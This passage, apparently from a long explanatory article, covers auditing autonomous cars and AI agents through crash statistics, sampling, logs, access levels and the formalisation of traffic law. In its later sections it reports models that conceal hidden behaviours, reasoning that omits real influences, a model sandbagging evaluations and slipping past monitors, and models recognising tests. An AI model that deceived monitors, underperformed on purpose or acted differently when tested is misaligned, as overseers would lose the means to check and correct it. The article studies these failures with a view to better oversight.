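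Those miles were not free of deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the human rate counts deaths regardless of fault. The San Francisco and Arizona crashes, with one death each, fall within the 271.3 million miles. With two deaths instead of none, the three in the rule of three becomes about 6.3, so the fleet would need around 580 million miles instead of 275 million to support the same claim. Its observed rate of about 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles is lower than the human rate, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.3, roughly twice the human rate.

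This comparison is rough and, in one respect, unfair to Waymo. When two human drivers collide and someone dies, the human rate spreads that death over the miles of both cars, while a death in a crash with a Waymo counts in full against Waymo's miles alone. The human rate has also varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Even at 1.4, a fleet with two deaths would need about 450 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatalities.

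The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that the company must file with the federal government, and other researchers can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, separately studied about 50 million miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes, and in a small sample from Austin the cars crashed slightly more often than people did.

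So by late 2026 there is good evidence that these cars injure fewer people on the streets where they drive. The evidence on deaths is encouraging but inconclusive, and totals pooled over years of software updates are weaker evidence about the current software. Crash rates are also a poor measure of how often the cars break the law, because an illegal U-turn at an empty junction adds mileage without adding a crash.

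### When most alarms are false

Instead of sampling, a program could examine every decision and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Then nothing depends on the luck of the draw, but rarity causes a different problem. If f is the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If a program with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate checks one million decisions that include 1,000 violations, it flags 900 of the violations and 49,950 of the 999,000 lawful decisions. Its precision is 900 out of 50,850, or about 1.8%. At two minutes per alert, a person would need about 1,700 hours to review them all. The same error rates gave a precision of 27% in the earlier invented example, where the base rate was 2% instead of 0.1%.

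Making the program more sensitive hardly helps, because precision would be only 2% even if it caught every violation. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% raises precision to about 15% and shortens the review to about 200 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of all alerts to be right. One way to get closer to that rate is to have a second, stronger checker re-examine the alerts before a person sees them.

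A precision of 1.8% is still useful. The 50,850 flagged decisions include 900 violations, while the same number of decisions chosen at random would include about 51. But reviewers have to find those 900 among alerts that are almost all false, and people tend to miss things under those conditions. If reviewers recognise 70% of the 900, they and the program together catch 630 of the original 1,000 violations.

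Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, write that computer-security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. They add that alerts about AI agents may call for harder judgments. If a bank's agent rejects a client, the reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, which probably takes more than two minutes.

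### Why samples work for banks and factories

Auditors have long checked banks and factories by sampling. Nobody expects an accountant to read every invoice or a match factory to strike every match. If sampling is good enough for the financial system, it's fair to ask why a fleet of robotaxis should need more.

The number of decisions to check depends on the kind of error. Suppose a bank's software charges the wrong fee on 2% of accounts. Checking about 150 accounts at random gives the bank a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, after which it can search the rest and refund the money. Sampling works here because the errors are common, independent across accounts, and reversible. Many of an autonomous device's errors are probably like this, and for those the main reason to use an oversight program is that it would be cheaper.

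An audit can also do good before it happens. Bodkin and colleagues expect researchers to try harder to understand their work if they know an auditor may question them, and they cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Similarly, the company responsible for a car's operational program may test it more thoroughly if it expects an audit, though that expectation won't change how the program itself drives.

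Sampling decisions in batches works much less well when violations come in clusters. In a hypothetical fleet, each car makes 1,000 decisions a day. On one car-day in 1,000, a car meets a road layout that confuses it, and 100 of its decisions that day are violations. There are no violations on other days, so 1 decision in 10,000 is a violation overall. An inspector who draws 30,000 single decisions at random from the whole record has a 95% chance of finding a violation. It is often more convenient to pull one car's complete record for a day. Thirty of these records also contain 30,000 decisions, but the chance that any of them covers a day with violations is only about 3%. The inspector has made only 30 independent checks, and would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

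Violations are likely to cluster in a fleet because one operational program drives many vehicles. Waymo has nearly 4,000 of them, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). A flaw in shared software can appear in every car that meets the same situation, whereas a human driver's bad habit stays with that driver. Sharing software also means that one discovered violation may expose a flaw in the whole fleet, and one fix may remove it. But an average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a local cluster. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues in Infobae that companies' aggregate safety figures can play down unusual cases and serve as public relations.

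Even a successful audit finds a catastrophic error only after the harm is done. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. An auditor who found the incident in a quarterly sample could help prevent the next one, but could not get the data back. If a single violation can kill someone, the tolerable rate may be so low that no feasible sample could confirm it, and a person or an automated system has to be able to intervene while the violation is happening.

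### Looking where violations are likely

Auditors can save a lot of work by checking more decisions where they expect violations, which is called risk-based sampling. Suppose a million decisions include 100 violations, and 80 of those occur among the 10,000 decisions that cars make near roadworks. The violation rate near roadworks is 0.8%, so about 370 checks there give a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 30,000 checks across the whole record. The checks take less than two days instead of half a year. Auditors can also check more decisions where a violation would do more harm, rather than where one is more likely. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications more closely than one that summarises meeting notes.

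The weakness is that somebody has to know in advance where to look. The other 20 violations are scattered among 990,000 ordinary decisions, a rate of about 1 in 50,000. An auditor who checks only near roadworks will never find them, but the audit report may still look reassuring because it contains so many checks. This matters more for autonomous devices than for banks. Bank auditors have generations of experience with how clerks and customers cheat, while a program may fail in ways that no human driver or clerk would.

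Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing some audits at random, or at random within each part of the organisation, so that auditors can follow trends without relying on their own suspicions. Random checks aren't a strong defence against rare, unexpected violations. If the auditor makes 6,000 random checks of the ordinary decisions in the example, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 violations is about 11%. Random checks are mainly useful for estimating the overall violation rate without bias, since the roadworks checks alone would greatly exaggerate it.

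### Getting hold of the records

These calculations assume that an auditor can sample from a complete record of decisions, but often there isn't one. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that logging every call to the AI model, reasoning step and tool use would be too expensive to be practical, and that several organisations hold the data and don't share them. To reconstruct one refusal, an auditor might need records from the bank, the AI model's supplier and a credit agency, and a way to tell which entries belong to the same client.

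The obvious way to save resources is to record fewer decisions. Network engineers, for example, log one in every 1,000 packets of internet traffic, and Srikumar and Nguyen offer this as a lesson for companies that use agents. This works well for measuring ordinary traffic but is risky for finding rare violations. If a million decisions include 100 violations, a log that keeps one decision in 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no violations, and auditors can't later find violations that weren't recorded. Srikumar and Nguyen also suggest keeping more detailed logs for riskier agents, which suits rare violations better but, like any risk-based sample, can miss violations where the risk was judged to be low.

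They also call for a common log format that would show which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with rules on who may see the logs and how long firms keep them. The rejected applicants in the Etzionis' bank case might take years to notice a pattern, and by then the bank may have deleted the records that would prove it. But keeping every applicant's financial details for years puts their privacy at risk.

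Records are hard to put together even for robotaxi crashes, which companies must report by law. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* took robotaxi crashes from federal reports, human crashes from state police databases and mileage from other sources. It also relied on reading crash descriptions to judge which crashes a person would have reported to the police, a method it calls "unsustainable" as the number of incidents grows. It put 22% of 736 crashes in that category, according to Carrier Management (2026). It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

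Incomplete mileage data can make a crash rate much less certain. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) had to estimate Waymo's miles over its study period from milestones the company had published. The plausible range was 100 to 130 million miles, which put the crash rate between 4.8 and 6.3 per million miles. Small changes to a reporting form matter too. According to Waymo, the federal crash report dropped the zip code for a few months in 2025. This made it harder to tell whether crashes in that period clustered in one place.

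Records of traffic violations are even more limited. California's new notices of noncompliance cover only violations that a police officer happened to see, so nobody can use them to calculate a base rate.

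## What inspection, logs and tests can show about a machine

Even a complete record of what a device did may not be enough for an auditor if the program is opaque, has changed since, or behaved differently because somebody was testing it.

### Three causes of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) describes three causes of opacity. Access removes secrecy and training removes a lack of technical skill, but neither does much about the third cause, the scale and complexity of machine learning. A large neural network turns an input into a decision using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and each weight plays a small part in many different decisions. An engineer who can read every weight and follow every multiplication still can't point to the ones that represent "this applicant has moved house too often".

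Even if a program "maintains no records" of its steps, as Etzioni and Etzioni put it, an engineer can usually run it again and save every intermediate number, provided the bank has kept the applicant's data and the version of the program that refused the applicant. The harder task is to work out what the numbers mean.

A bank could also avoid the problem by buying a simpler program. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should be made with models people can read, such as a short list of factors with points for each. Such a list is realistic for loans, but nobody has made one that can drive a car through a city.

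### The refused loans

The plaintiffs in the Etzionis' bank case relied on pairs of applicants in which the bank refused a Black applicant and approved a white one with an equal or lower credit score. Such pairs are weak evidence on their own, and the court needs to compare approval rates for Black and white applicants. Any program that considers more than the credit score will sometimes prefer an applicant with a lower score, so a lawyer who searched long enough could probably also find pairs in which the bank favored the Black applicant.

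Suppose a bank has 1,200 applicants with similar credit scores. The bank has removed race and zip code from the data, but the program still has data on which electricity company each applicant pays, and one small company serves only one side of town.

| | Pays the small company | Pays another company | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 42 of 120 (35%) | 60 of 80 (75%) | 102 of 200 (51%) |
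| White applicants approved | 35 of 100 (35%) | 675 of 900 (75%) | 710 of 1,000 (71%) |

The last column shows a disparity of 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.51 × 0.49/200 + 0.71 × 0.29/1,000), or about 3.8 points. A gap of more than five standard errors is very unlikely to be due to chance, and credit scores can't explain it because the scores are all similar.

The middle columns show how a program can produce the gap without receiving anyone's race. The program treats Black and white customers of the same electricity company identically, but 60% of the Black applicants use the small company and only 10% of the white applicants do. An auditor can find this cause with the electricity column, but would otherwise see an unexplained gap. A real program may combine hundreds of such details, none of which matters much alone.

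The court can't learn from the table how the electricity company came to affect the program's decisions. Perhaps a manager told the programmers to find a substitute for race that would look innocent. Perhaps the program learned from past repayments that customers of that company default more often. Or perhaps it learned from the decisions of earlier loan officers, who used to turn away people from that side of town. The first history involves a deliberate offence, the second may involve no bad intent, and in the third the program has copied somebody else's discrimination. All three could produce the same program, which would make the same decisions, so collecting more decisions won't help the court distinguish them. The evidence that would do so is in the training data, the instructions to the programmers and the bank's correspondence.

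Forbidding race as an input can make the disparity harder to find. An auditor needs applicants' race to compare the rates. US rules have generally required mortgage lenders to ask for it, but barred lenders from asking on most other consumer loans. Auditors of those other loans often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which adds errors.

### Judging conduct without the mechanism

This suggests an objection to the Etzionis, which is that people may not need to understand a program to judge what it does. Nobody understands how a human driver's mind works either, yet a police officer with a radar gun can establish that the driver was speeding.

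Auditors can check many rules without opening the program. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for judging AI systems by their outputs, and treats the ability to submit inputs and see the results as the minimum for an informative audit. It adds that AI systems suit this method because an auditor can query them repeatedly, whereas a human loan officer would notice the same application arriving forty times with one detail changed. In the invented example, an auditor who changed only the electricity company would see from the outputs alone that the approval rate fell from 75% to 35%.

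The objection holds when a rule concerns an outward act that leaves a trace and the question is whether the act happened, as with speeding, illegal U-turns and many disparities. It fails when the rule depends on the reason for the act. In the Etzionis' example, a cancer patient loses a loan, and the loss looks the same whether the bank's program used stolen medical records or made a lawful guess from purchases. Conduct is also a poor guide to what a machine will do in situations nobody has observed yet, and it gives an engineer little help with repairs.

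A machine's opacity doesn't prevent a person from finding most traffic violations in a good record. When a rule depends on intent, it matters how much more an auditor can learn by examining the machine's internals.

### What more access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate calculations and the ability to retrain the system. Grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. To audit a system's past conduct, an auditor also needs logs of what it did in ordinary use.

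| Access | What it could establish about the refused loans |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing one detail of an application changes the decision |
| Logs | Whether real applicants of different races had different approval rates, and which software version decided |
| Internals | Whether the program's intermediate calculations contain enough information to infer race |
| Development records | Where the program picked up the proxy, and whether anyone at the bank knew |

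Logs are most useful when the program's intermediate steps have names. After the fatal crash in Tempe, investigators could follow each change in how Uber's system had classified Elaine Herzberg, because engineers had built the system to sort objects into named categories. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands might leave an equally long log containing nothing as readable. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that auditing logs for past errors works only if the procedure can identify what happened.

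Casper and colleagues object to relying on outputs for two main reasons. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the result depends heavily on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A system may pass simple statistical checks for discrimination and still reach its decisions in a biased way. Casper and colleagues also warn that explanations built by changing inputs often fail to identify real causes. In the loan example, an auditor who changes the applicant's electricity company but not their other bills may create an applicant unlike any real person.

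Examining a program's internal calculations can support stronger claims than examining its outputs alone. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor with access to the chatbot's internal calculations can train a second program to tell conservative users from liberal ones using only those calculations. If the second program fails, the chatbot probably has no information about users' politics to act on. The same test would work for race and the loan program. If the second program succeeds, however, the result proves less, because a program may contain information that it never uses.

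In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much looking inside a model helps in practice. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to disclose it. An AI auditor then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

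The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with an ordinary chat interface. That rose to 58% with its best tool, a black-box method in which a helper program generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit, but on others they made little difference or even made the results worse. One of them, meant to push models towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. The auditor sometimes had useful evidence but failed to use it.

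This doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, who were writing about what each kind of access makes possible. The auditor in *AuditBench* was a fairly small model, the researchers had implanted the faults themselves, and better tools for reading internals may come. The best black-box methods in *AuditBench* also required feeding the model raw text, which many commercial services don't let customers do. But the results show that an auditor can have access to a model without understanding it. Even with ten guesses, the best configuration missed the hidden behaviour in about four attempts out of ten.

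No technical method replaces development records as evidence of what people intended. Companies have reasons to guard those records, including trade secrets and the risk of model theft. Casper and colleagues suggest hosting auditors on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors work at the plants they inspect. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, which rise as auditors get more access and rely less on the company's own statements. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

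### Reasons that a model writes down

Language models seem to offer a way around these problems, because many of them write out their reasoning in ordinary words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a bank's software agent writes that it refused a loan because of a short credit history, an auditor would like to take that as the reason.

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download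 and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

The better figures need some care, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models also mentioned some influences less often than others, and they mentioned a hint drawn from the user's own opinion about half the time. In a rough keyword count, hints came up in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an auditor who receives only the final answer misses most of the mentions.

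The problem also occurs without the hints planted in these experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument for each answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer, because any short explanation leaves things out and an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. That is a fair point about models, but it is less help to a refused applicant, since an explanation that gives three true reasons and omits race leaves out the reason the court needs.

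A model's written reasoning can still provide leads. If it reveals misconduct half the time, a reader can catch half of the misconduct. Researchers use the word "monitorability" for how well a reader can detect misconduct from what a model writes. Many monitoring systems depend on this weaker property, and it may be declining. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported lower monitorability than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that the model card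 calls the decrease "substantial".

OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that it has seen no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text. It also says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if a monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, less visible misbehaviour, or both.

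Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design in which the model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes anything. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further, until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque. An auditor whose procedure depends on reading models' reasoning is therefore relying on something that developers may remove for efficiency.

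### Software that changes between releases

A robotaxi company gathers recordings from its cars, uses them to train and test a new version of the software on its own computers, and then installs that version across the fleet. Contrary to the Etzionis' picture, an individual car doesn't keep learning or change its own driving rules as it drives, though it may receive new information, such as road closures, between releases.

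A recall that Waymo described in February 2024 illustrates the process. On 11 December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo began installing a corrected version on 20 December and finished on 12 January.

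Some driving software learns from human drivers, but it does so before its release. Tesla announced in 2024 that a new version of its driver-assistance system had learned city driving from millions of video clips, replacing most of the rules that programmers had written. A system like that could pick up bad habits, such as speeding, from the people in the clips. Bad habits can also come from design decisions. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, a feature the company had added on purpose.

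Each version stays fixed while it is in use, so a regulator can keep a copy, run it through simulations of past situations and compare it with the next version. Software agents are harder to check this way because their makers can change the underlying model, its instructions or its tools at different times, and some agents save notes from one task and use them in the next.

After a release, evidence about the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one. If a fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter and receives two major releases each quarter, each version covers about 25 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound for a single version at 12 deaths per 100 million miles, about eleven times the rate for human drivers in 2013. The company can reach a tighter bound only by pooling versions, which assumes that the updates did not make the vehicles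 less safe.

After a software update, most of what an auditor knew about the old version will often still be true of the new one. But the risk of a serious new violation adds up over many releases. If each release has a 5% chance of introducing one (an invented figure), the chance that ten releases in a row introduce none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A release meant to fix a violation can also fail to do so, as happened with robotaxis passing stopped school buses.

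Brundage and colleagues write that a correct audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend specifying the conditions under which each finding holds, and having it lapse automatically when those conditions change. A robotaxi's certificate, for example, could apply only to a particular software version and set of streets. Rerunning old tests on every release would catch a familiar problem that returned, but not a kind of failure that nobody had tested for.

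### Machines that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of machines that behaved differently under test, and they did so without AI. From about 2009, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. Regulators run these tests in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while its steering wheel hardly moves. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software recognized a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The car then ran its emission controls in full, but cut them back on the road.

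Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference without looking at the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid them to measure diesel exhaust in normal driving, which they did with portable instruments in three cars. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the instruments or diesel engines in general.

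The road measurements proved there was a gap but not what caused it, much like the approval rates in the bank case. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed the results on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update, which made only a limited difference. It admitted the truth after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

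*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice. As the Volkswagen case shows, this holds only if the system can't distinguish an auditor's queries from ordinary ones.

A language model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their test detector. The model can pick up on overly neat scenarios, generic names and obvious temptations to misbehave. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts to test whether models could tell evaluations from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison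 group and 50% for guessing. When Anthropic ran automated safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked in about 13% of the transcripts that it might be in a test. It could have recognised more of the tests without writing so.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. The newsletter Transformer reports that Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested Astra before its release, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Recognising a test doesn't show that a model would behave worse outside one. But when a model that recognises a test behaves well, it may be because it is being tested or because it would behave well anyway, and more tests of the same kind can't show which.

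The best available approach is the West Virginia team's, which is to measure the machine in ordinary use with instruments that its maker doesn't control. This is easier with a robotaxi than with a software agent. A closed test track may look different from a street, but an inspector who parks at an ordinary junction without warning changes almost nothing that the car could detect. For software agents, auditors can sample real work and compare it with the test results. If an agent refuses a prohibited action every time in tests but carries it out on some real tasks, the auditor has found the same kind of gap that the West Virginia team found in the Passat with portable instruments, and will likewise need to determine its cause.

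## Deciding what counts as an illegal or unethical act

Any checker needs a standard before it can find a violation. The West Virginia team could call a Volkswagen's exhaust excessive because the law set a numerical limit. Standards for driving vary in how much judgment they require.

A speed limit is a precise rule that anyone who knows the limit and the car's speed can apply, while a duty to drive with due care is an open standard. California's basic speed law, for example, forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the weather, visibility and traffic, even below the posted limit. Popular Science reports that a Waymo carrying two passengers drove over an exploding firework in San Francisco during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. Most people would call that careless, but a program that checked only for violations of precise rules might not flag it.

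In most US states, stopping to help at a crash is a moral norm, but the law doesn't require it of a driver who had no part in the crash. In Germany, failing to help can be a crime. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* distinguishes values that a community enforces by law from those it leaves to each person, such as giving to charity. One of its examples of the second kind is whether a car that detects an accident should wake a passenger asleep in the back seat.

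### From a traffic rule to a program

Even with a speed limit, a programmer has to decide what counts as a violation. Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013), in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue tickets for speeding. Given the same speeds and limits, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A driver who speeds for ten minutes might have committed one violation, or 600 if the program takes a reading every second. The base rate of violations therefore depends on how the programmer counts them, a choice police officers rarely face because they stop the car and write one ticket.

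Engineers often write traffic rules in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. A simple rule for red lights might be: at every moment, if the light facing the car is red and the car is behind the stop line, then it is still behind the line at the next moment. In notation:

□(red ∧ behind → ○behind)

Here □ means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ○ means "at the next moment". A program can check a car's log and report each moment when the condition fails.

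As it stands, this formula would raise many false alarms. California lets drivers turn right on red after a full stop, unless a sign forbids it, so the rule needs an exception (¬ means "not"):

□(red ∧ behind ∧ ¬lawful_turn → ○behind)

The programmer must now define a lawful turn. The car must have stopped, no sign may forbid the turn, and the car must yield to pedestrians and to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard. Deciding how close is too close takes judgment, so this precise rule contains an open standard. The program will flag lawful turns if the programmer defines the exception too narrowly, and miss dangerous ones if the definition is too broad.

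Rules can also conflict. A police officer may wave a car through a red light, and the program must recognise what the officer is doing and give the officer priority over the signal. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in November 2026 a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were creating a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway. In a traffic break, patrol cars usually weave across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. A car that overtakes them might still satisfy every formula about speed, lanes and signals.

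Sometimes the law itself settles the conflict. The officer who stopped Google's slow car in 2015 was concerned that it was impeding traffic. California's rule against impeding traffic excuses slow driving that is necessary for safety or required by law, so a car can't break the rule merely by keeping to the speed limit while others speed past. But somebody still has to judge whether Google's 25 mph cap was necessary for safety.

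The formula also assumes that the light is red. On the street, a camera has to detect the red light, and low sun or a truck may obscure it. Speed readings have errors too. If an instrument with a standard error of 1 mph measures a car at 36 mph in a 35 mph zone, the chance that the car was speeding is about 84%, based on that reading alone. Someone has to decide whether that is enough to flag the car. If the oversight program relies on the same camera and software as the car, and the software misclassifies a red light as green, the log will record the crossing as lawful.

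### How far researchers have got

Henry Prakken, a researcher in law and AI, examined Dutch traffic law in *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (2017) and discussed exceptions, conflicting rules, vague terms and the need for common sense, all of which have long made law hard to program. Researchers have mostly responded by writing selected groups of rules as logical formulas. Rizaldi and colleagues (2017) did this for German overtaking rules. They then used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to produce software that checks whether a vehicle follows the rules and provably matches the formulas. This rules out mismatches between the software and the formulas, but it can't prove that the formulas match what the law means.

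Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) wrote Chinese traffic laws in a specialised language for *LawBreaker*, a program that searches for situations in which driving software breaks them. In a simulator, they tested it on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. *LawBreaker* found 14 violations, and 173 of its test cases ended in accidents. This is good evidence that formal rules can expose illegal driving before release. It is weaker evidence of how a checker would perform on the street, because a simulator can supply the exact position of every car and the colour of every light. The search's sensitivity also can't be calculated from the number of violations it found, because that number doesn't show how many it missed.

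An open standard can become a formula if somebody chooses the numbers. California forbids following another car more closely than is reasonable and prudent. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a minimum distance at which a car could still stop in time if the car ahead braked hard. If both cars travel at speed v, and the follower doesn't speed up before it reacts, the distance is:

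d = vr + v²/2b − v²/2B

Here r is the follower's reaction time, b is the minimum deceleration at which it will brake, and B is the maximum deceleration at which the car ahead might brake. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a reaction time of half a second and B at 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 35 metres if b is 4 m/s² and about 18 metres if b is 6 m/s². So the same driving may count as careful or careless depending on an assumption about brakes. The formula at least makes that assumption explicit, so a regulator can challenge it.

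Legislators and regulators could help by writing rules with machines in mind. Under rules the California DMV adopted in 2026, emergency officials can send robotaxi companies the boundaries of an area their cars must avoid. According to the department's summary, companies must direct their fleets "to leave the identified areas within two minutes" of receiving the message. This is much closer to a program than "drive with due care", but a programmer could still take it to mean either that the company has two minutes to send the instruction or that the cars have two minutes to leave.

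### When people disagree about what is wrong

No formula exists for most ethical standards. The Etzionis proposed using labelled dilemmas to train programs, but in the same article they call it problematic to rely on what the community holds to be ethical, partly because poll answers change with the wording and order of the questions, and the same person may answer differently when asked again. The labels have the same problem because they are answers to poll questions.

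People who label a video of a car squeezing past a cyclist may disagree because one of them was careless, because the video doesn't show the car's speed, or because they differ on how much risk is acceptable. Collecting more labels can correct for carelessness, and a better video would show the speed, but neither will settle a difference in values. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) gathered about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories on whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The preference for sparing younger people over older ones was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia than elsewhere. Drivers almost never face these artificial dilemmas, but averaging all the answers would have hidden a difference that matters to anyone setting a worldwide standard.

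The usual practice when labellers disagree is to keep the majority's label and discard the rest. If three of five labellers call a manoeuvre careless, a program that learns the label perfectly will still disagree with the other two. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon and colleagues (2021) measured how much this can inflate a program's score, using online comments instead of driving. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, software for detecting toxic comments scored 0.95 against a single label per comment, but 0.73 against the stable opinions of individual labellers.

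A program trained on majority labels predicts how most of its labellers would judge similar cases. This is useful for conduct that nearly everyone condemns, such as driving at a pedestrian to make them hurry. For contested conduct, a flag means only that one side had more labellers. Keeping all the labels would be better, because the program could then flag cases that 95% of people would object to and pass evenly divided ones to a person with the authority to choose between the two sides.

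### Learning values from a person's behaviour

The Etzionis' ethics bot avoids the need for a common standard by inferring each user's own standard from their behavior. If someone buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and gives to the Sierra Club, the bot would conclude that they care about the environment and set their car to idle less and use the air conditioning sparingly. The Etzionis think this would work better than asking, because people tire of answering dozens of questions and often describe themselves inaccurately. For example, someone may claim to attend church every week but usually play golf instead.

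The working example is the Nest thermostat, which observes a household for a week and then sets the temperature to suit it. That shows a device can learn a routine, but a preferred temperature is hardly a moral view, and behaviour may not reveal a person's moral views. Someone may drive a Prius because petrol is expensive, or buy the cheapest food because they can't afford any other. A person who speeds to work every day may sincerely think speeding is wrong.

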